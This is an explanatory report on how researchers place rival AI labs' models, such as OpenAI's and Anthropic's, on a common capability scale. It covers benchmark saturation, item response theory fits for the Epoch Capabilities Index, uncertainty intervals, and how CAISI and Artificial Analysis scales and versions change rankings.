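# Comparing the progress of rival AI labs on a common capability scale

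## Why rival labs need a shared measure

AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish test results with each new model. The tests differ from company to company and from year to year, so anyone comparing the companies' progress has to combine the results first. Researchers do this by using whatever results exist to estimate a capability score for every model on a single scale. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners often have to compare pupils who took different tests.

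A model is a trained AI system, such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6, and it is released when its developer opens it to outside users. Rival releases can come very close together. In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within an hour of each other, according to IBM's *A tale of two models, and the larger story for enterprise AI*. Because this report compares capability, it defines a frontier lab by performance, as a company whose models are at or near the best available. *California SB 53* (2025) instead defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, regardless of how well the model performs, according to Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained* (2026).

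A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. In SWE-bench Verified, the model has to fix real bugs in public software projects.

### Why one benchmark is not enough

A benchmark separates models only while their scores are somewhere in the middle. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give an example from each end. The original GPT and its successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was much the better model. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, so nobody could rank them by it. (The floor isn't always 0%. Blind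 guessing earns about 25% on four-option questions, and errors in the answer key can hold the ceiling below 100%.)

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared five recent models. On three sets of advanced high-school mathematics problems, every model scored between 95% and 100%. One set has 58 problems, so the gap between its best and worst scores is about two problems. Someone who saw only these results would have judged the models equal, but on a set of hacking challenges their scores ranged from about 32% to just over 70%.

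*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score that looks reachable. If the best models bunch together at a low score, the paper calls it stagnation, since a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. The definition of saturation doesn't depend on human performance. Models can all beat people on a test and still differ measurably from one another.

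To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues take the best score on a benchmark, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divide the difference by its standard error (roughly, the size of difference that luck with the questions would produce):

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and then S = exp(−R²)

S runs from 0 to 1 and approaches 1 as the top five scores get closer together. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had an S of at least 0.7, which the study classifies as high or very high.

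That count depends heavily on how the study treats test size. The standard error depends on the number of questions in a test, and Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of that number so that a few very large tests don't distort the results. If the best model scores 95% on a 400-question test and the fifth best scores 92%, the square root gives an S of about 0.86, and the benchmark counts as highly saturated. Using all 400 questions gives an S of about 0.05. When Akhtar and colleagues tried both settings on their real data, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band. The study is therefore good evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but weaker evidence that about half of them are saturated.

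Benchmarks usually take one to three years to saturate, according to *Interpreting ECI* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results. In the data of Akhtar and colleagues, 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old were already saturated. If a comparison of two labs covers several years, most of the benchmarks it starts with will saturate before it ends.

Labs move on to harder tests, but not all to the same ones. Akhtar and colleagues counted 190 benchmarks in 61 evaluation reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Labs also stop reporting scores on older tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that neither GPT-5.6 nor Claude Opus 5 came with a score on MMLU, a broad general-knowledge test, or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, though both tests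 had been standard. A developer may leave out a test because it is saturated, costs too much to run, or would produce a result that looks bad, and outsiders often can't tell which.

The choice of tests can greatly change how far behind a model appears to be. CAISI (2026) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model matched American models that were about two months old. On CAISI's own suite, which the agency had fixed in advance, it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Some of this six-month difference may come from what the suites cover rather than from flattering selection, since CAISI's suite included hacking and abstract-reasoning tests on which the model did worse.

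### Comparing candidates who sat different papers

Schools have the same difficulty. *Module 6 Linking and Equating I CTT Methods* (2025), a teaching text on examinations, gives the example of a 40-question test that has new questions each year and whose average score rises from 27 one year to 30 the next. The pupils may have improved or the new questions may have been easier, and the two averages alone aren't enough to tell which.

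Scores on two exam papers can be compared if the papers share questions or candidates. DataFirst's *IRT analysis* (2026) describes repeating some of the old questions in the new paper. The OECD does something similar in PISA, its international survey of school pupils. It spreads the questions over several test forms with shared content, and each pupil answers only a fraction of them. *Scaling of Student Test Data*, from the US education statistics agency NCES, points out that percentages correct are then misleading, because one pupil's questions may have been harder than another's. Analysts instead estimate a score on a common scale. If enough pupils sit both papers, their results also show how much harder one paper is than the other, which makes it possible to compare two pupils who have no paper in common.

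AI researchers mostly rely on this last kind of overlap, with models as the candidates. Suppose there are three models and two tests:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | not run |
| Model B | not run | 55% |
| Model C | 60% | 40% |

Model A's raw score on Test 1 is 15 points higher than Model B's on Test 2. But Model C took both tests and scored 20 points lower on Test 2, so Test 2 is harder. Model A beat Model C by 10 points on Test 1, and Model B beat Model C by 15 points on Test 2. Measured against Model C, Model B is 5 points ahead of Model A and would probably have scored around 75% on Test 1.

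This reasoning relies on latent capability, an ability that nobody observes directly and that researchers infer from a model's results on many tests. Each model gets one capability number, and each test gets a difficulty on the same scale. Plain subtraction is too crude for real use because it can produce impossible scores. For example, if Model C had scored 95% on Test 1, Model B's predicted score would be 110%. Working scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's public scale of latent capability, instead use an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 0% and 100%.

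The example also assumes that Model C is equally good at both kinds of test. Suppose its developer had trained it heavily on the subject of Test 2, and it would otherwise have scored 30% there instead of 40%. Then Test 2 is harder than it looks, and Model B should be rated higher. This error can't be detected when only one model links the tests. Using dozens of linking models reduces the effect of any one unusual model, but a bias that many of them share would still distort the comparison.

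The analogy with schools also has limits. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard tools were made for testing people, whereas AI data usually has fewer test-takers and far more questions, and the test-takers' abilities may fall into clusters. Models from one developer often resemble each other more than pupils in a class do.

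### How sure a score is

Model B's 5-point lead is also very uncertain. If each test has 100 questions and each answer is an independent draw, the sampling errors in the four scores behind the lead combine to give a margin of about 19 points either way. The true difference could be anything from a 24-point lead for Model B to a 14-point lead for Model A.

A range like this is an uncertainty interval. Most published ones are 95% intervals, meaning the method used would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 ± 28 on its own scale and OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini at 749 ± 46. The difference is 51 points. Its margin is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, or about 54 if the errors are independent. The interval for the difference just includes zero, so DeepSeek's model may not really be ahead, and CAISI sensibly describes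 the two models as similar.

Intervals cover only the kinds of error included in the calculation. An interval that accounts for luck with the questions leaves out the effect of choosing different tests, and the DeepSeek case suggests that this can be the larger problem.

### What "ahead" can mean

News coverage often judges which AI lab is ahead by how much customers spend. The Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* quotes an economist at the finance company Ramp, who found that in mid-September 2026 Ramp's business customers were spending more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since December. Anthropic led again by the end of that week. Vinod Khosla, who is not neutral because he was an early investor in OpenAI, prefers to count tokens (the units of text that models process) rather than revenue, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026) reports.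 Prices, sales teams and outages all affect such figures, so a lab can have the better model but a smaller share of spending.

Even the question of capability alone has more than one part, and two more terms help separate them. The frontier is the highest capability score that any released model has reached by a given date. A lab's trajectory is its own best score to date, plotted against time. It jumps when the lab releases a model that beats its previous best and otherwise stays flat. It never falls, because releasing a weaker model doesn't lower the lab's best score.

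Someone who asks which of two labs is ahead might want to know whose best model scores higher today. Or they might want to know how long after its rival one lab reaches the same score, or which lab is improving faster.

One lab can have the better model while its rival improves faster. Suppose Lab X is at 100 points and has been gaining 10 points a year, while Lab Y is at 95 and has been gaining 20. Lab X's model is better by 5 points. Lab Y is six months behind, because Lab X passed 95 half a year ago. But Lab Y is improving twice as fast, so if both rates hold, it will catch up in another six months. All three statements are true, so either company could publicize whichever one favors it.

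Points don't convert into months at a fixed rate, either. If Lab X had been gaining 20 points a year, the same 5-point gap would have been a delay of three months. CAISI's chart for DeepSeek V4 Pro plots scores against release dates, with a fitted trend line for each country's leading models. The eight-month figure is a horizontal distance on that chart.

### Who makes the comparisons

Epoch AI and CAISI both put many models on one scale. Epoch AI combines results from many sources with its own tests, while CAISI uses tests it runs itself. The company Artificial Analysis also publishes an index. The research organisation METR measures something more concrete, which Ho and colleagues describe as how long people typically take to do the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. Labs also do this work internally. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes on the organisation,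 Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and added many private tests, so its internal scores can't be compared with the public ones. OpenAI and Anthropic make a natural running example. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, as The Indian Express' *How Anthropic leapfrogged arch rival OpenAI to a near-$1 trillion valuation* recounts, and the two now compete for the same business customers. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), one observer's essay on the industry in the second quarter of 2026, counts only five companies able to spend the billions that a leading model costs. It calls the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic the most pivotal, though it warns against counting Google out. It also judges the race between the two too close to call, and the choice of measure matters most when a race is close.

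## Estimating capability from incomplete test results

In the example of three models and two tests, plain subtraction could predict a score of 110%. Researchers avoid this by using a curve to link capability to scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the technical description of the ECI, gives the curve as:

expected score = σ(α_b[C_m − D_b]) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b[C_m − D_b]))

Here m is a model and b is a benchmark. C_m is the model's capability, reported as its ECI score. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which the expected score is 50%. α_b is the benchmark's slope, which controls how fast the expected score rises with capability. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. It is written out on the right-hand side, where e is about 2.718. The formula comes from item response theory (IRT), a statistical theory from educational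 testing for estimating test-takers' abilities and test difficulties together.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. They are WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
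| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row follows from the formula. An expected score of 80% requires α_b(C_m − D_b) to equal about 1.39, and 20% requires −1.39, so the distance between the two capability levels is 2.77 divided by the slope. ARC-AGI is better at separating two models that are both near 145, but WeirdML stays informative over a much wider range.

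The formula also converts a lead in points into a difference in expected scores. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.21, a model at 150 has an expected score of 50%, and a rival at 155 has an expected score of about 74%. If the slope were 0.08, the rival's expected score would be only 60%. If the two models were at 165 and 170 on the steeper benchmark, they'd score about 96% and 98.5%, which most readers would take for a tie. A 5-point lead on that benchmark always multiplies the odds of success by about 2.9, so they rise from 1:1 at 150 to 2.9:1 at 155.

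Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That equal spacing depends on using a logistic curve. Fitting a different S-shaped curve could give the same ranking but different gaps between models.

### Working backwards from the scores

If someone already knew a benchmark's difficulty and slope, one score p would be enough for a rough estimate of a model's capability:

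C_m = D_b + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α_b

A model that scored 72% on ARC-AGI, for example, would have a capability of 145.4 + 0.94/0.21, or about 150. But researchers don't know the difficulties and slopes in advance, so they have to estimate them and the capabilities together from the same scores.

Two models' scores are enough to estimate a benchmark's slope and difficulty, but the estimate is sensitive to small changes in either score. In data that Epoch AI published for an earlier edition of the index, GPT-5 nano had an ECI of 138.81 and scored 8% on FrontierMath, while GPT-5 mini had an ECI of 141.96 and scored 19%. The only logistic curve through both points has a slope of about 0.32 and a difficulty of about 146.6. If GPT-5 nano had scored 10% instead, the slope would be about 0.24 and the difficulty about 148. A change of two percentage points in one score can thus move the estimated difficulty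 by about 1.5 points, so a fit needs scores from many models on each benchmark.

The three-model example works the same way. Model A scored 70% on Test 1, Model B scored 55% on Test 2, and Model C scored 60% on Test 1 and 40% on Test 2. Suppose both tests have a slope of 1, and set the difficulty of Test 1 at 0. Model A's capability is then 0.85 and Model C's is 0.41. Since Model C scored 40% on Test 2, that test's difficulty must be 0.41 above Model C's capability, at 0.81. Model B's 55% on Test 2 puts its capability 0.20 above that difficulty, at 1.01. Its expected score on Test 1 is therefore 73%, close to the 75% that subtraction gave. If Model C had scored 95% on Test 1, Model B's expected score would have been 97%, whereas subtraction would have given an impossible 110%.

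However, the result depends on the slopes. If Test 2 has a slope of 2, its difficulty comes out at 0.61 and Model B's capability at 0.71, so Model A is now ahead. Both versions fit the four scores perfectly, so the fit gives no sign of a problem. Finding out which slopes are right would require results from more models on both tests.

### Fixing the zero and the unit

Even unlimited data would not determine the capability scale's zero point or the size of its unit. The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every capability and difficulty changes no expected score. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes also leaves expected scores unchanged. For example, a model at 150 on a benchmark with difficulty 145.4 and slope 0.21 has the same expected score as a model at 300 on one with difficulty 290.8 and slope 0.105.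 Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. Temperature scales also need a convention for the zero point and the size of a degree, and Celsius and Fahrenheit use different ones.

Ho and colleagues fixed their scale with a benchmark, setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, at 0 and its slope at 1. GPT-5's capability on that scale was 2.65, a number that is hard to interpret. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead uses two anchor models, whose scores Epoch AI sets by convention at 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. A comment with Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* specifies GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much computation the model spends on an answer.

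The conversion takes one line, where "raw" means a capability on the original scale:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (raw − raw of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (raw of GPT-5 − raw of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

Ho and colleagues' estimates can serve as an example, though they used GPT-5 at high effort. The estimates were 1.60 for GPT-4, 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the June 2024 version) and 2.26 for Claude Opus 4. After conversion, GPT-4 would be at 125 and Claude Opus 4 at about 141.

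One anchor comes from Anthropic and the other from OpenAI. This doesn't favour either company, because shifting and stretching a scale can't change the order of the models on it, but the anchors do affect how large a lead looks. Suppose new results increase the measured distance between the two anchors by 10% and leave the distances between other models unchanged. Because the anchors are fixed 20 points apart, one newer model's 5-point lead over another shrinks to about 4.5 points, although neither model has changed. Epoch AI also warns that it may revisit the anchors as new models and benchmarks come in.

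Scores can also change when Epoch AI adds a new model's results. Epoch AI fits all the data jointly, so the new results can alter the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, and with it the estimated capability of every older model tested on that benchmark. Comparisons between labs should therefore use scores from the same edition of the index.

### The 2025 fit: least squares

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have had 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths were missing, and the average model had seven or eight results. They left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer, since it would do little to link the tests. They also left out systems built for a single benchmark, such as the many specialised set-ups for SWE-bench Verified. If a model had several results on one benchmark under different settings, they used the highest.

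Each model has one unknown and each benchmark has two, for a total of 255. Fixing the scale's zero and unit removes two, leaving 253 to estimate from the 1,324 scores, or about five scores per unknown.

The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. At this point the expected score of every model on every benchmark is 50%. The program then adjusts the numbers repeatedly to make this total as small as possible:

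sum of (actual score − expected score)² + penalty for large values

The first part is ordinary least squares. The second, regularisation, prevents some estimates from growing without limit. Without it, a model that scored 100% on everything would have no best estimate, because a higher capability would always fit slightly better. The calculation takes a few seconds.

Ho and colleagues checked the fit by comparing expected with actual scores. The average R², the share of the variation in scores that the fit accounts for, was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. This is good for a formula that gives each model a single number, but the program had already used those scores to choose the estimates, so predicting scores it had never seen would be a harder test. The errors also differ somewhat from lab to lab, which a single number can't capture.

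Difficulty estimates are less reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Most models score close to zero on a new benchmark, which puts them on the flat part of the curve, where very different difficulties predict nearly the same scores. Ho and colleagues suspected that their fit had overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks. This matters for comparing OpenAI with Anthropic because only the hardest benchmarks still separate the two companies' best models.

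The error bars in the 2025 paper are difficult to interpret. Ho and colleagues calculated each one by moving a model's capability away from the best estimate until the total error of the fit had grown by 5%. A wide bar means the data only loosely constrain the estimate of that model's capability. But the 5% threshold is arbitrary, so the bar has no stated probability of containing the true value, and readers can't use two bars to calculate the probability that one lab's model is better than its rival's.

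### The present fit: a range of answers

The ECI now uses a Bayesian method, which assigns a probability to every possible value instead of giving a single best estimate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists the report on the change, by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry, under 4 November 2026. The stated reasons are better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparison of models.

Scores from before that date, including those in Epoch AI's September 2026 table, come from the older method. In that table, OpenAI's o1-mini scores 136.64, with a 90% interval from 132.97 to 138.02. The difference between one lab's September score and a rival's December score would be partly due to the change of method.

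The new method keeps the same curve. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the fit covers 59 benchmarks and the index reports scores for 264 models. The calculation uses only benchmark results, not when a model came out, who made it or how much computation went into it, so a lab's reputation can't raise its models' scores.

A Bayesian calculation combines a prior for each unknown with a likelihood. The prior describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. The likelihood describes how probable the actual scores would be if the unknowns had particular values. The result is the posterior, the range of values that remains plausible given the scores.

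Epoch AI gives capabilities and difficulties wide, flat priors, with every value from −50 to 50 on the raw scale equally plausible. Its priors for the slopes are more informative, because it uses all the benchmarks together to estimate how much slopes typically vary. This pulls the slope of a benchmark with few results towards the typical value, while the slope of a benchmark with many results depends mostly on those results. In the three-model example, such a prior would favour similar slopes for the two tests, but it couldn't rule out the version in which Model A is ahead.

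For the likelihood Epoch AI uses a beta distribution, a family of probability curves for quantities between 0 and 1. A beta distribution with these settings gives exactly 0 and exactly 1 no usable probability, so the program first moves such scores to 0.001 or 0.999. Each benchmark also has a noise level, σ_b (this σ is a number and has nothing to do with the logistic function). If μ is the expected score, the typical distance between actual and expected scores is:

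standard deviation = 2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ))

With a noise level of 0.1, a model expected to score 50% will typically score within about 10 percentage points of that, and one expected to score 95% will typically score within about 4. Under least squares, a 5-point miss counts equally at both levels, but under the beta distribution, the miss at 95% is stronger evidence that the estimate is wrong. The beta distribution also gives less weight to benchmarks whose results scatter widely.

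These formulas make it possible to work out how much one score reveals about a model. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats a benchmark as a measuring instrument whose precision depends on its slope, difficulty and noise. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses the noise around the fitted curve to set the overall sensitivity. In the new ECI formula, if the difficulty and slope are already known, the uncertainty from one score is roughly:

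uncertainty in capability ≈ 2σ_b / (α_b √(μ(1 − μ)))

Suppose ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a noise level of 0.1. A score of 50% then locates a model to within about 1.9 points on ARC-AGI and about 5 points on WeirdML. In a fit, the weight of a result grows with the square of its precision, so the ARC-AGI score would count almost seven times as much as the WeirdML score. This ratio follows from the benchmarks' slopes and was not set by hand at Epoch AI. A few steep benchmarks near the level of the best models can therefore largely determine which lab ranks ahead. A score of 99% on ARC-AGI would locate a model only to within 9 or 10 points, which is close to useless for comparing two leading labs.

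This also helps to explain the rule for including models. Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 after normalisation. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including the extreme ones. The FAQ mentions a looser minimum of four benchmark results of any size, under which a model with 97%, 98%, 99% and 99% would have qualified. Under the newer rule it doesn't, and a lab whose latest model has results mainly on easy tests has to wait for harder ones. (Epoch AI's own tests also provide some protection against labs reporting only their best results.)

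The posterior is too complicated to write down as a formula, so a program draws samples from it. Each draw is a complete set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that is plausible given the scores. The standard run makes 1,000 draws in each of four separate chains. A pilot run comes first because the unknowns are strongly correlated. If a benchmark is harder in one draw, the models that did well on it are usually more capable in that draw too. Epoch AI accepts the result only if the four chains agree closely.

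A model's published ECI is the average of its capability over the draws. Its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those draws. If the formula and the priors are right, there is a 90% probability that the true value lies inside this interval. That is a more direct meaning than the intervals earlier in the comparison have. For the same uncertainty, a 90% interval is about a sixth narrower than a 95% interval, so its width isn't directly comparable with the 95% margins on other scales.

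### What the anchors do to everyone else's interval

Epoch AI converts each draw to the ECI scale separately, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 each time. These two anchors therefore have no stated uncertainty, even though their test results are noisy like any other model's. The conversion passes their uncertainty on to the rest of the scale. GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 20 points by definition, so the intervals can't show how well the evidence supports it.

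The effect on other models grows with their distance from the anchors. Suppose that each model's fitted score has an independent error of about one point before the conversion. After the conversion, the error is about 1.2 points for a model at 140, halfway between the anchors, about 1.9 at 160, and about 2.4 at 170. Errors in the two anchors change the size of a point, and that change adds up over the many points between GPT-5 and a model far above it. In a real fit the errors are partly shared between models, so the numbers will differ, but this effect alone will tend to give newer models wider intervals.

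Comparisons between new models are less uncertain than the models' individual scores. Suppose two rivals score 160 and 165 under the same assumption. Treating their intervals as independent would give an error of about 2.9 points for the difference. The correct figure is about 1.5, because a mistake in the anchors moves both scores in the same direction and mostly cancels out. The intervals of two models can therefore overlap even when the evidence that one is better is fairly strong.

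An analyst who has the draws themselves can avoid the problem by subtracting one model's score from the other's within each draw. If OpenAI's model is ahead in 3,600 of 4,000 draws, the probability that it is more capable is 90%, again assuming that the formula is right. This is probably the new method's most useful feature for comparing two labs.

### Whole benchmarks or single questions

Standard IRT uses a record of which questions each test-taker got right. Ho and colleagues, and the ECI after them, use only a model's average score on each benchmark. For MMLU, one number replaces roughly 16,000 right or wrong answers. They used averages because question-level results aren't available for many benchmarks, and requiring them would have meant a much smaller dataset covering a shorter period.

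The averages don't show which questions a model got right. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theories of capability behind AI evaluations, points out that question-level IRT can give two models different abilities even when their accuracy is the same, because questions differ in discrimination, meaning how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. Suppose a test has four questions of equal difficulty, two with a discrimination of 2 and two with a discrimination of 0.5. One model gets only the two high-discrimination questions right, and another gets only the two low-discrimination ones right. Both score 50%, but the usual IRT estimate of ability is about 0.86 for the first model and about −0.86 for the second. Whether that is an improvement depends on what capability means. Someone who wants to know how many such tasks a model can do would sensibly call the two equal.

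Averaging also creates a flaw that Ho and colleagues acknowledge. If someone splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and enters them separately, the benchmark gets about twice the weight, even though no model has answered any new questions. For example, a fit might use two equally precise benchmarks. On the first, Lab X's model has an estimated capability of 155 and Lab Y's 145, and on the second the estimates are reversed, so both models average 150. If the first benchmark is split in two, Lab X's model averages about 151.7 and Lab Y's about 148.3. The split alone gives Lab X a lead of more than 3 points. It would also shrink the stated uncertainty by about 18%, because the fit would count three results instead of two.

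The Bayesian method doesn't solve this, since it treats a model's results on different benchmarks as independent once its capability is known. For example, Epoch AI lists FrontierMath four times among the benchmarks in its fit, with an old and a new version of both Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4. Separating the tiers is reasonable because Tier 4 is much harder, but a model with results on both versions of the same tier could have its skill at this kind of mathematics counted more than once. How much this affects the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic depends on which of their models have results on which versions.

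*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing the missing question-level results in a common format, so that researchers can find questions that don't work as intended. They could also check whether a benchmark measures one coherent ability, or whether its scores partly reflect question format or answers leaked into training data. Ho and colleagues also regard a question-level version of their method as a promising next step.

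### Can the statistics cope with so few models?

A question-level fit is also risky because AI benchmarks have few test-takers and many questions. Jiang and colleagues tested how this affects the estimates. They couldn't use real AI models alone, since nobody knows a real model's true ability, so they took question properties and spreads of capability from six widely used benchmarks and simulated right and wrong answers under three common IRT models. They then ran four estimation methods on the simulated answers to see how reliable the resulting rankings, predicted scores and question properties were. The methods were marginal maximum likelihood, a classical tool of educational testing; Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family of sampling methods that includes Epoch AI's; variational inference, a faster approximation; and a method that uses a neural network. The study covered 18,000 combinations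 of conditions.

Classical methods could become impossible to run on large benchmarks. Those that did scale could produce unreliable model rankings and estimates of question properties when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Both conditions are common in AI.

These results don't apply directly to the ECI. It has many more models than benchmarks, the reverse of what Jiang and colleagues examined, and its flat priors don't assume a bell curve. The count of 264 models is a little misleading, though, because a comparison of OpenAI's best model with Anthropic's depends mostly on the few benchmarks that neither has saturated and the few models that do reasonably well on them. Moving to question-level data would remove the arbitrary weights that come from splitting benchmarks. But it would bring the index closer to the conditions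 in which Jiang and colleagues found unreliable rankings, because publishing more answers would add thousands of questions without adding any models.

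## Choosing a scale, and how the choice changes the ranking

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, fits its capability scale to results on individual questions. Several other organisations score OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, each on its own scale, and the scales don't always put the same company ahead. Some of these scales can't be used to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026.

### CAISI's scale: the odds of solving a task

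In the formula that CAISI uses, a model has a capability θ, a question has a difficulty δ, and:

probability of success = σ(θ − δ)

CAISI uses the ECI's curve without the slope parameter. This is called one-parameter IRT because difficulty is the only parameter for each question. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicts well. It also has fewer unknowns to estimate, which helps with data from only 35 models on 16 benchmarks. The drawback is that it assumes every question separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply.

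That assumption gives the scale a simple unit. A lead of a given size multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question, and CAISI spaces its scores so that 200 points treble the odds. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999. The lead of 261 points means:

odds ratio = 3^(261/200) ≈ 4.2

If Opus 4.6 has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about an 81% chance. If Opus 4.6 has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 has about a 32% chance. The two scores have margins of error of 28 and 27 points. If those errors are independent, the margin of error on the lead is about 39 points, and the true ratio of the models' odds is probably between 3.4 and 5.2. But GPT-5.5 came out 11 weeks after Opus 4.6, so the comparison doesn't show how far apart the two labs were on any one day.

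The ratio of 4.2 applies to single tasks, not to benchmark averages. On CAISI's hacking benchmark the two models scored 71% and 46%, an odds ratio of 2.9. Averaging shrinks the ratio because both models solve the easiest questions and fail the hardest. But that can't fully explain the ratio of only 1.1 on SWE-bench Verified, where the models scored 81% and 79%. Someone who wants a model for fixing software bugs would therefore learn little from the overall lead.

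CAISI gives equal weight to its five fields (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a field. If someone split a mathematics benchmark in two, mathematics would still count for a fifth of the total, which limits the splitting problem that affects the ECI. But CAISI also chose to make hacking a fifth of the total, and this choice affects the gap between models. GPT-5.5 led by 25 percentage points on the hacking benchmark, so a suite with less hacking would probably show a smaller gap.

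The scale supports comparisons across years because it estimates the difficulty of old and new questions together. But it covers only 35 models, so it has far fewer points on each lab's trajectory than the ECI. There is also no fixed conversion between the two scales. Tripling the odds of success takes about 5 ECI points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, but about 14 on one as shallow as WeirdML.

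### Artificial Analysis: an average of current tests

Artificial Analysis calculates its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of test scores, rather than estimating a latent capability. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge.

One index point is one percentage point of this average, and how much a model must improve to gain one depends on the test. A model can gain a point by solving about five more of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, or about nine more of the 132 coding tasks in FrontierCode 2.0. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, gaining a point through the accuracy part of the score would take about 300 more correct answers out of 3,000.

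In a close contest the weights can decide who leads. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57. Astra did better on both science tests, with 63% against 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science and 72% against 61% on a set of hard physics problems. If science counted for half of the index instead of a quarter, and the other three categories shrank equally, Astra would lead by one or two points. (Its physics score comes from a slightly lower effort setting, so this is approximate.)

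Changing the tests has a larger effect. An average score falls when harder tests replace easier ones, even if no model has changed. In January 2026, the top score on the Artificial Analysis benchmark dropped from 73 to 50 when version 4 replaced version 3, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*.

Nor do all models drop by the same amount. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both came out at the start of September 2026, and their scores on three versions of the index give three different results:

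| Version | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 66 | 61 | Anthropic by 5 |
| 4.3 (September 2026) | 53 | 53 | none |
| 5 (October 2026) | 49 | 57 | OpenAI by 8 |

Artificial Analysis made two rounds of changes between the first two rows. Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, which the best models had saturated, and added GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents. Astra scored 33.2% on GDP.pdf and Fable 5.1 scored 26.2% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 4.3 introduced a newer edition of Terminal-Bench, which tests models on command-line tasks, and added AutomationBench-AA, which tests them on office workflows across several business applications.

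There was a good reason to change the tests. On version 4.1, Astra was level with GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model it succeeded, whereas on version 4.3 Artificial Analysis put it 6 points ahead. The older tests may have become too easy to show an improvement. But versions 4.1 and 5 test different work, and the models may differ in what they do best, so OpenAI's 8-point lead on version 5 doesn't mean Anthropic's 5-point lead on version 4.1 was wrong.

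No single correction would convert one version's scores into another's, because different models' scores change by different amounts. From version 4.1 to 4.3, Fable 5.1 lost 13 points and Astra lost 8. Claude Opus 5 lost 12, falling to 51 from the 63 that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in August with version 4.1.1. Even version 4.1.1, a patch that upgraded the AI models that do the marking, raised scores slightly.

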